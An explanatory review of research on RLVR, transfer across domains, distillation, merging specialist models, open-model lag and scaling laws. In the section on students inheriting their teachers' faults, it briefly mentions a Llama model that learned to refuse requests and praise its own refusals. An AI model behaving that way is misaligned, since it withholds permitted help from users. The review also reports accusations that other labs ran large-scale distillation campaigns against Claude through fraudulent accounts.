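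Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a simpler objection to many papers on RLVR, including this one. A few worked examples in the prompt can raise a base model's score without any training, so a model said to reason better after RLVR should at least beat that baseline. A base model may fail only because it doesn't give its answer in the format the test requires. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* found that changes in formatting came first and had the larger effect. After 2,000 further training steps, though, accuracy under lenient scoring rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which the paper counts as a modest but real gain in reasoning.

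### What pretraining has to supply

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, asked why Qwen models improve so easily. In one experiment, they trained models repeatedly on the same eight mathematics problems. A general-purpose 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 32.1 points on MATH500 by the time its training reward levelled off. A run with 2,048 problems had gained no more by the same step. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained 10.8 points from eight problems and needed at least 512 to improve much more widely.

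Eight problems are too few to teach a model enough mathematics to gain 32 points, so the Qwen model must have had most of that ability already. In another run, a larger Qwen model gained 21 points on MATH500 after training on eight puzzles about networks. Some apparent transfer between subjects may therefore be an existing ability that almost any training would bring out.

The Llama model memorised the answers and reached a near-perfect training reward after 55 steps, compared with 170 for the Qwen model. When Rahman and colleagues replaced half or more of the correct answers with wrong ones, the Llama model's test results got worse but its training reward hardly changed, which suggests that it memorised the wrong answers just as readily. Qwen models behaved similarly on the network puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text, so the difference seems to come from how well pretraining covered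 the subject and not from anything peculiar to Qwen.

Rahman and colleagues found that how often a model's reasoning steps supported its final answer before training predicted whether it would improve, while the variety of its answers did not. They then took a Llama base model that had failed, continued its pretraining on mathematical text and fine-tuned it on written-out reasoning. After that, it improved under all three kinds of weak supervision they tested: few problems, wrong answers and rewards based on the model's own output. This is better evidence than the comparison between Qwen and Llama, which differ in many ways besides their pretraining data. It also means that developers can change the limit by preparing a model before reinforcement learning begins.

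### What small models show about frontier training

Most of these experiments used open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and far less training than a frontier laboratory can run. In a talk on their paper, Yue and colleagues reported that the result also held for Magistral Medium, a Mistral model that they described as near the frontier in reasoning. They called this experiment preliminary and limited their overall claim to current RLVR in the open-source community. They also listed larger models and more varied environments among the possible ways past the limit.

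Participants in *tsinghua paper does rl really incentivize reasoning capacity*, a LessWrong discussion, doubted that the result applies to commercial models. One quickly compared OpenAI's GPT-4 with its early reasoning model o1. With one attempt per task, o1's time horizon was 39 minutes and GPT-4's was 5, a ratio of 7.8. With eight attempts, the horizons were 151 and 24 minutes, a ratio of 6.3, so the extra attempts narrowed the relative gap only slightly. But Yue's curves crossed only at tens or hundreds of attempts, and o1 may differ from GPT-4 in more than its reinforcement learning.

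Size probably matters because a stronger base model solves more hard problems at least occasionally, and GRPO can reinforce those successes. Rahman and colleagues saw this on a small scale. Their smallest models failed the network puzzles in all 16 attempts, so they had to use models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to get any training signal. Pretraining may set a limit for every model, but that limit may be much higher for frontier models.

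The distinction between sharpening and adding is also less clear in long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps, and a base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the whole task about once in a million attempts, so its pass@256 is about 0.02%. If training on shorter tasks raises its reliability to 95% per step, it completes the long task 36% of the time. The model has gained a new ability by the standard of pass@256, although training has only made it more reliable at steps it could already do.

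## Whether gains carry over to harder problems and other domains

When a task has no automatic check, or a model never succeeds at it, progress has to come from training on something else. Researchers measure how much of the gain carries over by training a model on one kind of task and testing it on another. Their results range from large gains to slight losses, and much of the difference comes from which model they started with.

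### Changing the prompts and the reward separately

Training on mathematics with a verifier differs from training on conversation with a reward model in both the prompts and the reward. Yin and colleagues, whose mathematics-trained model was an earlier example of partial transfer, varied the two separately. Every run used the same algorithm (PPO) and 5,000 prompts. The prompts were competition mathematics, web questions in many subjects (mostly science and engineering) or ordinary chat requests. A verifier or a reward model scored the responses, but only the reward model scored responses to chat requests, because those have no reference answers.

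Training the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on chat requests improved its MATH500 score almost as much as training it on mathematics. Training on mathematics with a verifier raised the score from 71.6% to 79.8%. Training on chat requests with a reward model raised it to 79.2%, although only 4.4% of those requests concerned mathematics or statistics and the reward model was never given a correct answer. The mathematics-trained model scored slightly higher on the harder AIME problems, at 14.3% against 11.7%. Yin and colleagues suggest that a strong reward model may have learned to recognise some correct reasoning.

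Performance in conversation depended on both the training prompts and the reward. On the open-ended requests of AlpacaEval 2, the base model won 4.3% of its comparisons, the mathematics-trained model 29.9% and the chat-trained model 61.2%. Replacing the verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points when training on the same mathematics problems and 12.7 points, from 35.1% to 47.8%, when training on the web questions. Training with a reward model can apparently help more when good answers differ in more than their final result.

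RLVR therefore transferred to conversation, but the win rate levelled off lower. After five passes through the mathematics problems, the model's win rate was 27.2%, and ten more passes added less than three points. Training on a wider range of checkable questions didn't raise the win rate much either. General-Reasoner-4B, which another team trained with a verifier on about 230,000 web questions, scored 30.3%.

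An informal guess on LessWrong is that crossing from checkable to uncheckable tasks takes perhaps 3 to 10 times as many samples. The experiment supports this only in part. Training on 1,000 chat prompts reached 34.8% and helped more than training on 5,000 mathematics problems, so the multiple was more than five. But a fixed multiple implies that enough extra samples will close the gap. If training with a verifier levels off at around 30% or 35%, no number of extra mathematics problems will raise the model to 61.2%.

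Training on mathematics doesn't always improve results in other subjects, even when their answers can be checked reliably. On GPQA-Diamond, the multiple-choice science test, the mathematics-trained model scored 43.4%, the same as the base model. The test has only 198 questions and scores on it moved by several points during training, so a small gain or loss could have gone unnoticed.

### Law, medicine and finance

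*Breaking Barriers* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) included tests of legal, medical and financial questions, which are closer to professional work than chat requests are. It used 16 tests to compare each of 18 published models with the version it had started from. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.9 percentage points in the subjects each model had trained on and lowered them by 3.2 points elsewhere.

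These averages are less informative than they look, because two programming models account for the whole average gain in the trained subjects. They gained 30.1 and 25.0 points in programming, and without them the average change would be about −0.2 points. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, their scores rose from 0.5% and 5.0% before training to 76.8% and 81.7% after it. Both starting models specialised in code, so they must already have been able to write short programs. They probably gave answers in a form that the test couldn't parse.

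Some of the losses have a similar explanation. A Skywork model trained on mathematics and code fell from 64.2% to 7.1% on TabFact, a test of judging whether statements about tables are true. Guessing would get about half of these right, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Counting how many models improved or got worse is less sensitive to such extremes. Of the 18 models, 12 got worse outside the subjects they had trained on, and only 10 improved within them.

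Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment in which they used GRPO to train three copies of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Each copy was trained on 40,000 problems in mathematics, programming or knowledge-based subjects. The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.1 points in mathematics and lost an average of 1.8 points in the other two areas. Its score on HumanEval, a programming test, rose from 65.2% to 68.9%, and its score on the legal test barely changed, but its score on the financial test fell from 52.0% to 44.7%. In a longer run on mathematics, the gain in mathematics grew from 1.7 points after 100 steps to 4.7 after 1,200, and the loss elsewhere grew from 0.3 points to 1.5.

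They think training carries over when two areas call for similar reasoning. To test this, they had a language model label the steps in solutions to problems from each area as planning, calculating, checking and so on. They measured how much the mix of steps differed between areas, with 0 meaning identical. The difference was 0.18 between mathematics and programming, 0.29 between mathematics and knowledge-based subjects, and 0.69 between programming and knowledge-based subjects.

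This fits the gains in programming, but the results for the third copy of the model are harder to explain. After training on knowledge-based questions, it improved at mathematics and got worse on the knowledge-based tests. Its average training reward had risen by 71%, so it had learned to answer the questions it practised on. Hu and colleagues conclude that subjects like law and finance have too little in common for practice in one to help with another. Questions in these subjects also depend on facts, and a reward of 0 or 1 is a poor way to teach a small model facts it doesn't know.

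### Transfer between six kinds of checkable task

In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) give the most detailed picture of transfer between subjects with checkable answers. Their training set, GURU, covers mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation", in which a model predicts a short program's output or works out its input. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on 3,000 problems from one area at a time.

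Mathematics, programming and science improved after training in almost any area. For the 7-billion-parameter model, mathematics scores rose by 17.0 points after training on mathematics, 16.5 after training on science and 5.8 after training on logic puzzles. Logic, tables and simulation improved mainly after training on their own data. Logic scores rose by 25.4 points after training on logic, but by at most 4.4 after training on anything else. Table scores rose by 23.2 points after training on tables and by at most 8.7 after other training, and simulation scores rose by 8.0 and at most 2.5.

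The contrast is sharpest for zebra puzzles, in which a list of clues determines who lives in which house and what each person owns. Training on logic puzzles raised the base model's score from 4.1% to 42.2%, while training on mathematics, programming, science or tables did not change it. The pattern across the six areas was very similar for the 32-billion-parameter model.

The smallest gains may be noise. Each test had at most 200 problems, so a gain of 1.5 points is at most three problems. Cheng and colleagues also reported the version of each model with the highest average score on these same tests, which makes small gains look slightly better than they are.

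Transfer was weaker on difficult tests. Training on mathematics raised scores on MBPP from 66.0% to 71.0%, but scores on LiveCodeBench, a harder programming test, rose only from 10.8% to 11.8%. Transfer also depended on the difficulty of the training problems. When Cheng and colleagues kept mainly the harder mathematics problems, the model scored 21.7% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 15.8% after training on the full range. But its score on HumanEval, a programming test, was 73.1% instead of 82.3%, barely above the base model's 72.6%. A developer who selects problems to get the best mathematics scores may therefore lose most of the benefit to programming.

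Training on all six areas together worked about as well in each area as training on that area alone. This fits Amodei's view that developers can keep adding environments, but it doesn't test his prediction, which is about work that developers leave out. Cheng and colleagues trained larger versions on up to 92,000 problems and tested them on two benchmarks outside the six areas: IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, and LiveBench, a mixed set of questions.

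At 7 billion parameters, the broadly trained model scored 35.8% on IFEval and 18.6% on LiveBench, slightly below the 39.6% and 19.8% of General-Reasoner, which was trained on a narrower range of questions. At 32 billion, the broadly trained model was level with the better of two mathematics-trained models on IFEval (55.5% against 55.3%) and ahead of both on LiveBench (34.3% against 28.8% and 28.3%). Broad training may help larger models more, but different teams trained these models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of breadth.

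### Harder problems within a subject

Practice on easy problems may also help a model with harder ones in the same subject. In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguished three ways a mathematics problem can go beyond the training problems. It can be a more complex version of the same problem, combine two skills the model learned separately, or need an approach that training never called for. They wrote 40 problem templates with adjustable difficulty and used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which had already been through some post-training, on 1,000 problems at a time.

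Training on easy problems usually improved accuracy on slightly harder ones, but by very different amounts. On logic-grid puzzles, where the model started at 30%, training on the two easiest levels added 61 points at those levels and 53 points on harder puzzles. In geometry, where the model started below 15%, the gains were 31 and 8 points. For finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, the same training raised accuracy at the third level from 6% to 10%. Accuracy at the fifth level stayed at 3%, even when Sun and colleagues trained the model on all four levels below.

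The model did worse when it had to combine skills. In one example, it practised finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and, separately, the roots of polynomials. It then had to find the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. The model usually improved at both separate skills, but this almost never reliably helped with the combination. Some of this shortfall is expected, because a model that gets each of two steps right 70% of the time will get both right only about 49% of the time, even if it knows exactly how to combine them.

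Problems that need a new approach were the hardest. During training, the model met cubic equations that it could solve by listing the possible fractional roots and trying each one. The test included equations such as

$$x^5+10x^3+20x-4=0$$

which has no fractional roots. Substituting x = t − 2/t turns it into t⁵ − 32/t⁵ = 4, which is a quadratic equation in t⁵ with solutions 8 and −4. Taking t⁵ = 8 gives x = ⁵√8 − ⁵√4, or about 0.196. Someone who only tries fractions will never find this, however accurately they calculate. After training, the model was better at the familiar problems, but its accuracy on the unfamiliar ones stayed near zero in most categories.

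This result is fairly severe, but it comes from a small model and a narrow form of training. The familiar approach worked on every training problem, so finding other approaches earned no extra reward. Training on a mixture of problems that need different methods might produce a different result.

*Generalization of RLVR Using Causal Reasoning as a Testbed* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found better transfer on problems that share a method. Each problem describes ten yes-or-no variables and how they affect one another, then asks for a probability. With variables such as rain, a sprinkler and wet grass, an association question asks how likely rain is if the grass is wet. An intervention question asks how likely the grass is to be wet if somebody turns the sprinkler on. A counterfactual question asks how likely it is that grass that was wet would still have been wet with the sprinkler off.

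Lu and colleagues trained Qwen models on 8,000 questions of one of three kinds and tested them on all three. At 7 and 32 billion parameters, models trained by RLVR did better on the other two kinds than models fine-tuned on the correct answers. RLVR's advantage was largest on the more complex questions. After RLVR, the models more often eliminated variables one or two at a time instead of writing out one enormous sum. They also confused interventions with observations less often. These habits help with more than one kind of question, which probably explains the transfer.

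The comparison also favours RLVR because the RLVR models reasoned before answering, while the fine-tuned models answered immediately. A 32-billion-parameter model that reasoned without further training beat the fine-tuned one on association and intervention questions.

RLVR failed where models had too few early successes. When models were trained and tested on counterfactual questions, it did worse than fine-tuning at every model size. The models never tried the standard method, which involves a second copy of the network, and hints in the prompt made little difference. The 3-billion-parameter models attempted proper calculations before training but rarely got them right. After RLVR, they often guessed instead, presumably because calculating earned them little reward. Sun and colleagues saw something similar in DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model from early 2025. In its wrong answers to one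 kind of matrix problem, calculation fell from about 65% of its reasoning at the easiest level to below 40% at the hardest, while guesses increased.

### Why the results differ

The main results are below, with gains in percentage points over each starting model.

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, 4B base model | Mathematics, verifier | MATH500 | +8.2 |
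| | Mathematics, verifier | Open-ended requests | +25.6 |
| | Chat, reward model | MATH500 | +7.6 |
| | Chat, reward model | Open-ended requests | +56.9 |
| Yin and colleagues, 3B Llama | Mathematics, verifier | Open-ended requests | +2.5 |
| Hu and colleagues, 1.5B Qwen | Mathematics | Programming and knowledge | −1.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, 3B Llama | Mathematics | Programming and knowledge | +1.4 |
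| Cheng and colleagues, 7B base model | Science | Mathematics | +16.5 |
| | Mathematics | Programming | +2.6 |
| | Mathematics | Logic | +1.5 |
| | Logic | Logic | +25.4 |
| Sun and colleagues, 7B Qwen | Easy logic-grid puzzles | Harder ones | +53 |
| | Easy geometry | Harder geometry | +8 |
| | Common divisors, levels 1–4 | Level 5 | 0 |
| Lu and colleagues, 3B to 32B Qwen | One kind of causal question | Other kinds | Ahead of fine-tuning from 7B |

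The largest difference is probably between models that can already answer a request and models that can't, such as the base model in Yin and colleagues' main experiment. On Arena-Hard, another test of open-ended requests, 25.6% of its answers hit the length limit, compared with 3.2% after training on mathematics with a verifier. Part of its improvement in conversation must therefore come from learning to end its answers.

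When Yin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a Llama model that could already follow instructions, mathematics training raised its win rate only from 20.8% to 23.3%, while chat training raised it to 35.1%. The Llama model also learned less mathematics, gaining 3.2 points on MATH500, so it had less to transfer, but its result is still much weaker than the base model's.

The gain in programming needs the same caution. The Qwen model's HumanEval score fell from 58.5% to 7.3% after one pass through the mathematics problems, then rose to 81.1% after five. The model can't have forgotten how to program and relearned it from mathematics, so these changes must largely reflect how it presented its answers. The improvement on MATH500 was mostly real, since reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of answers to 19.6%, while format errors were only 1.8% to begin with.

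Hu and colleagues' Llama model scored 20.1% on a medical exam before training on mathematics and 53.5% afterwards. It can't have learned medicine from mathematics problems, so it probably became better at using or presenting what it already knew. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model had less to gain in this way because it had already learned to reason and answer questions from DeepSeek-R1.

Pretraining may explain why some subjects benefit from training in others. Cheng and colleagues suggest that base models are pretrained on a lot of mathematics, code and science, which almost any reinforcement learning can bring out, but on few logic puzzles. They didn't measure how much of each the pretraining data contained, but the idea fits Rahman and colleagues' finding that Qwen models did poorly on network puzzles, which are rare in pretraining text. If the idea is right, law and business should benefit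 too, since both are common in ordinary text. Hu and colleagues didn't find this with their Qwen model, perhaps because it was too small to have retained much of either.

Model size clearly affects whether RLVR works at all, as Lu and colleagues found with their smallest models, but its effect on transfer is less clear. Lu and colleagues found that the gap between familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question generally shrank as models grew, while Hu and colleagues saw no such trend among published models of different sizes. The largest model in any of these training experiments had 32 billion parameters.

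The choice of judge affects the open-ended results most. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as judge, Yin and colleagues' mathematics-trained model scored 29.9% and their chat-trained model scored 61.2%. With Gemini 3.8 Flash as judge, the same models scored 8.9% and 21.9%. Both judges put chat training well ahead, so the ranking seems reliable. But Gemini didn't judge the base model, so its scores can't show how much mathematics training improved the model's conversation.

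## What distillation passes on and where it stops

Reinforcement learning has to find a good answer before it can reinforce one. Distillation skips this search because the student learns from a teacher that can already do the task. It also doesn't require checking the answers, since a student can imitate a legal memo in the same way as a proof. Distillation could therefore pass on abilities that no verifier can measure, as long as some teacher has them.

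### Imitating the teacher's text

In the simpler form, off-policy distillation, the teacher writes responses and the student trains on them with the next-token objective of pretraining. For a prompt x and a teacher's response y, the loss is the cross-entropy

$$L_{\text{off}}(\theta)=-\sum_{t}\ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

where y_t is the token at position t and y_{<t} is everything before it. The loss is small when the student gives a high probability to each token the teacher wrote.

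Suppose the whole vocabulary is "melt", "roll" and "freeze", and the models must continue the sentence "In a hot pan, ice cubes will". The teacher gives the three words probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the student gives them 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60. If the teacher writes "melt", the student's loss is −ln 0.10, or about 2.30, and training makes the student more likely to write "melt". Once the student also gives "melt" a probability of 0.80, the loss on that word falls to about 0.22.

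The drawback is that the student only practises continuing text the teacher wrote. When it later makes a mistake the teacher never makes, it has had no practice at recovering, and further mistakes follow. This problem is known as exposure bias (*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Scoring the student's own text

In on-policy distillation the student writes the response, and the teacher calculates how probable it finds each token. The version in Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, published by an AI company in October 2025, minimises a quantity called the reverse KL divergence:

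$$L_{\text{on}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\sum_{t}\big(\ln\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\ln\pi_{\text{teacher}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

Each token's advantage is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's. In the example, the student most often writes "freeze", which gets an advantage of ln 0.05 − ln 0.60, or about −2.48. "Roll" gets −0.69 and "melt" gets +2.08. The loss is the average of the negated advantages, weighted by how often the student writes each word, which gives 0.60 × 2.48 + 0.30 × 0.69 − 0.10 × 2.08, or about 1.49. It falls to zero when the two models' probabilities match.

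Training on the teacher's text and on-policy distillation behave very differently when the student almost never writes the right word. If the student's probability for "melt" were 0.001, one teacher-written example would produce a loss of 6.9 and a strong correction. With on-policy distillation, the student would write "melt" only about once in a thousand attempts, so at first it would mostly learn to prefer "roll" to "freeze". Thinking Machines Lab therefore starts with the teacher's text and then switches to on-policy distillation.

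### Why a score on every token teaches faster

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage, so one mistake in a 2,000-token derivation counts against the correct steps too, and finding it takes many more attempts. A teacher's scores for each token show immediately where the mistake is, and they provide a signal even when every attempt at a problem fails.

In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter student treated a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic. The 235-billion-parameter teacher penalised the words that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which followed predictably from the text before it.

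The company measured the difference by training an 8-billion-parameter base model on mathematics with reinforcement learning, then using the trained model as the teacher for a fresh copy of the same base model. Reinforcement learning took 70 steps to reach its final level, and the student reached the same level in fewer than 10. The student needed an estimated 50 to 100 times less compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher.

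In another run, the student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single calculus problem and roughly matched the teacher on the 2024 AIME. One problem can't teach a model competition mathematics, so the training must mainly have improved the student's use of knowledge it already had. Thinking Machines Lab's explanation is that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to search for a good strategy, while distillation copies the strategy without repeating the search.

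Alibaba's Qwen team found a similar advantage for on-policy distillation. After off-policy distillation, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised this to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU hours, while on-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU hours. Thinking Machines Lab, which set out to replicate these results, raised its own student from 60% to 70% with an estimated 9 to 30 times less compute than further imitation of the teacher's text would have needed. That estimate extrapolates from a smaller run to two million prompts, so it is less certain than the Qwen figures.

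These results are mostly from mathematics problems that a model answers in one response. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a summary of a later paper, describes the token-by-token signal as surprisingly brittle on long tasks.

### DeepSeek's comparison

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares distillation with reinforcement learning on 32-billion-parameter Qwen models. One model was trained with reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and science for more than 10,000 steps. The other was trained on 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning.

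| Test | Reinforcement learning | Distillation | DeepSeek-R1, the teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH500 | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

The distilled model did better on every test. On the AIME, it closed 78% of the gap between the reinforcement-learning model and the teacher, but on GPQA-Diamond, which depends more on scientific knowledge, it closed only 43%. The smallest student, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on MATH500 and 33.8% on GPQA-Diamond, where guessing would get about 25%. Small models may learn ways of reasoning from a teacher more easily than facts. The difficulty of the test probably matters too, since the same student scored only 16.9% on LiveCodeBench.

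The comparison understates the compute that distillation requires because it leaves out training DeepSeek-R1, which had to happen first. DeepSeek concludes that distillation is economical and effective, but that going "beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

### Merging specialists into one model

Developers also use distillation to combine models they trained separately. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compares this with training one model on everything at once. The experiment started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen base model, fine-tuned on 14 million examples. Five copies of the fine-tuned model then went through RLVR, each in one area: mathematics, programming, science, following instructions or using tools. In the last stage, the fine-tuned model became the student, and the specialist in each area scored the student's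 responses to prompts from that area.

The merged model averaged 61.6% over nine tests, and a model trained on all five areas together averaged 61.2%. The joint model needed 58.3% as many GPU hours. About 80% of the merged model's extra hours went to training the specialists and the other 20% to distillation. Some laboratories may still prefer separate training because they can improve one specialist without retraining the others.

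The study also tested whether training in one area helps in another. The starting model scored 50.1% on a test of tool use, and the specialists in the four other areas scored between 49.6% and 50.6%, so their training hadn't transferred. The tool-use specialist scored 59.1% and the merged model scored 61.4%, which suggests that practice in other areas starts to help once a model has also practised using tools.

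A model can also relearn lost skills from an earlier version of itself. Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a mixture of company documents and chat data. Its accuracy on questions about the company rose from 18% to 36%, but its score for following instructions fell from 85% to 79%. Distilling from the original model then brought the instruction-following score back up to 83% and raised accuracy on the company questions to 41%. Distillation may therefore partly address Tworek's worry that continued training is too fragile for a model in use, although this was one small model and one round of updating.

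Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a June 2026 report on a model of the same name, describes training three specialist models: one for science and mathematics, one for programming and tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. Microsoft then consolidated them into one model. The company used self-distillation, in which a version of the model itself is the teacher, but did not distil from any other company's model. It also tried to keep AI-generated text out of pretraining, and began reinforcement learning without first showing the model any examples of written-out reasoning.

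Microsoft reports that the model scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME and 87.7% on a recent version of LiveCodeBench. A laboratory can therefore reach a high level on checkable problems without a stronger teacher, at least when it starts from a trillion-parameter base model and runs reinforcement learning for thousands of steps. Microsoft also argues that imitated abilities lack the "steerability and robustness" that long reinforcement learning requires, but its scores don't establish this. That would require comparing the same base model after the same training with and without an outside teacher.

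### Whether a student can surpass its teacher

The distillation loss is lowest when the student matches the teacher, so it doesn't train the student to outperform the teacher. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored below DeepSeek-R1 on all four tests. But a student with several teachers can combine their abilities. The merged model in *To Mix or To Merge* scored 80.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 77.7% for the mathematics specialist, a lead of about one problem on a 30-problem test. It also scored 93.9% on a test of following instructions, compared with 90.9% for the specialist in that area, but fell slightly short of the programming specialist on one of two programming tests.

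Developers can also train a student on only its teacher's best responses. DeepSeek-R1 solved 79.8% of the 2024 AIME problems with a single attempt but 90.0% within 64 attempts. A verifier could pick out the correct solutions, and a student trained on those would learn from better responses than DeepSeek-R1 typically gives. Even without an answer key, taking the most common answer from many attempts raised DeepSeek-R1's accuracy to 86.7%. This method works only when answers are short enough to compare, so it can't be used for research plans.

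Reinforcement learning after distillation can take a student further, as it did in NVIDIA's long training run, but this again requires a way to check the student's answers. Where no such check exists, combining teachers is the most promising of these options, though each teacher must already be good at part of the task.

### How much of the frontier outsiders can copy

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The main targets were programming, tool use and reasoning in multi-step tasks. DeepSeek's prompts also had Claude grade responses against rubrics, which would let a developer use Claude's judgement as a reward.

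The reported volumes have since grown. *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic told US senators in June that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) later put Alibaba's figure at more than 151 million between May and July. By comparison, DeepSeek's student models learned from 800,000 examples.

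Anthropic made these attributions itself and uses them to argue for limits on chip exports to China. It claims that the rivals' advances depend "in significant part" on what they extracted. The number of exchanges isn't evidence of this, because it doesn't measure how much any model improved. Outsiders who receive only Claude's text are also limited to a less efficient form of distillation. They can imitate the text or use Claude as a judge, but they can't calculate the reverse KL divergence, which requires the teacher's probability for every token.

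The lag of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, gives a rough idea of how quickly others catch up. *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, reports an average lag of about four months behind closed models since January 2026. For each day up to late May, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the most recent date on which no closed model was significantly better on Epoch AI's index of many benchmarks. Requiring the open model's score to be strictly higher lengthens the lag to six months.

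MAI-Thinking-1 shows that a lab can get this close to the frontier without copying. Microsoft trained it without an outside teacher and describes it as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The frontier had reached Sonnet 4.6's level on Epoch AI's index by November 2025, with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, so Microsoft was about seven months behind if its description is accurate.

Open models fall further behind on less familiar tests. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts them 4–6 months behind on public benchmarks and 8–10 months behind on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily get. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports lags of 6–7 months in cybersecurity and about 7 months on a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

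We would expect this if distillation passed on performance at familiar tasks better than it passed on general ability, but there are other explanations. Developers of open models may simply train harder for public tests. Outside companies that host the models for private testing sometimes run them imperfectly, which would lower the models' scores. According to Interconnects, a newsletter on AI models, standard evaluations also use simple tools instead of the programming environments in which developers trained the models. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the newest open models can do many of the same programming tasks as closed ones.

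Comparing open models with closed ones doesn't isolate the effect of distillation, because closed companies distil their own models too, and open models also differ from closed ones in compute and data. A more direct test would train two copies of one base model, one by distillation and one by reinforcement learning, until they had equal scores on public benchmarks. If the distilled copy then did worse on newly written problems of an unfamiliar kind, distillation would be the likely cause.

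### Teachers for work that nobody can check

Once one capable model exists, distillation is most useful for work that can't be checked. If a model learned to write excellent research plans, other developers could train their own models on those plans without being able to grade them. *DeepSeek-R1* describes supervised fine-tuning as crucial for tasks such as creative writing, where reliable rewards are hard to define.

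Distillation copies ability from a teacher model, so the first teacher has to get its ability some other way. In mathematics, it can do so through reinforcement learning. A first teacher for research plans would have to learn from human experts, from a judge's rewards or through transfer from checkable work. If it learned only from experts, the plateau Ord expects near the level of the best people would still apply, and distilling it into more models wouldn't raise that level.

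A student also copies its teacher's faults. Thinking Machines Lab calls reverse KL "unhackable" because a low loss always means that the student's behaviour has a high probability under the teacher model. This doesn't help if the teacher is bad. A student trained on the Llama model that had learned to refuse requests and praise its own refusals would learn to do the same. Students can also copy the wrong things from a good teacher. Thinking Machines Lab cites a 2023 study by Gudibande and colleagues in which students picked up a teacher's style and confidence but not necessarily its accuracy. In mathematics, such errors can be found by checking an answer key, but a client might not notice the errors in a confident legal strategy until the case was lost.

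## What more training compute buys

All the methods described so far need a check, a judge or a teacher to learn from. But if Amodei's Big Blob of Compute hypothesis is right, a lab might get better research plans and legal strategies mainly by training a larger model for longer. How likely this is depends partly on whether the extra compute goes into pretraining or reinforcement learning.

### What falling loss predicts

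Pretraining doesn't need a verifier, because the next word of a legal memo is as easy to look up as the next line of a proof. Its loss is the average of −ln p over a large body of text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss falls smoothly as compute C grows, and researchers usually describe it with a power law:

$$L(C)=L_\infty+\frac{D}{C^{\alpha}}$$

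Here L_∞ is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. D and α are constants fitted to smaller training runs. If α were 0.05, ten times the compute would remove 1 − 10^−0.05, or about 11%, of the loss above L_∞. Developers use such laws to compare training recipes before paying for a large run. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports that the company fitted one to a series of small models and found that its new recipe could match the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute.

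The scaling law doesn't predict how well a model will do a particular task, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on judging a legal strategy correctly, and the probability a model gives those tokens rises from 10% to 90%. The average loss falls by ln 9 / 10,000, or about 0.0002, which is too small to notice. The loss can also fall without any improvement on those tokens. And since the text includes bad strategies as well as good ones, a model that predicts the text better won't necessarily give better advice.

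### The ceiling on reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a similar law for reinforcement learning. They found that an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, fitted better than a power law:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R is the share of attempts that succeed, and R₀ is its value at the start. A is the ceiling that R approaches as training continues. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises. In the longest run, B was 1.70. At that value, training with twice C_mid achieves 76% of the possible gain, and training with ten times C_mid achieves 98%. Beyond that, more training on the same recipe can add at most the remaining 2%.

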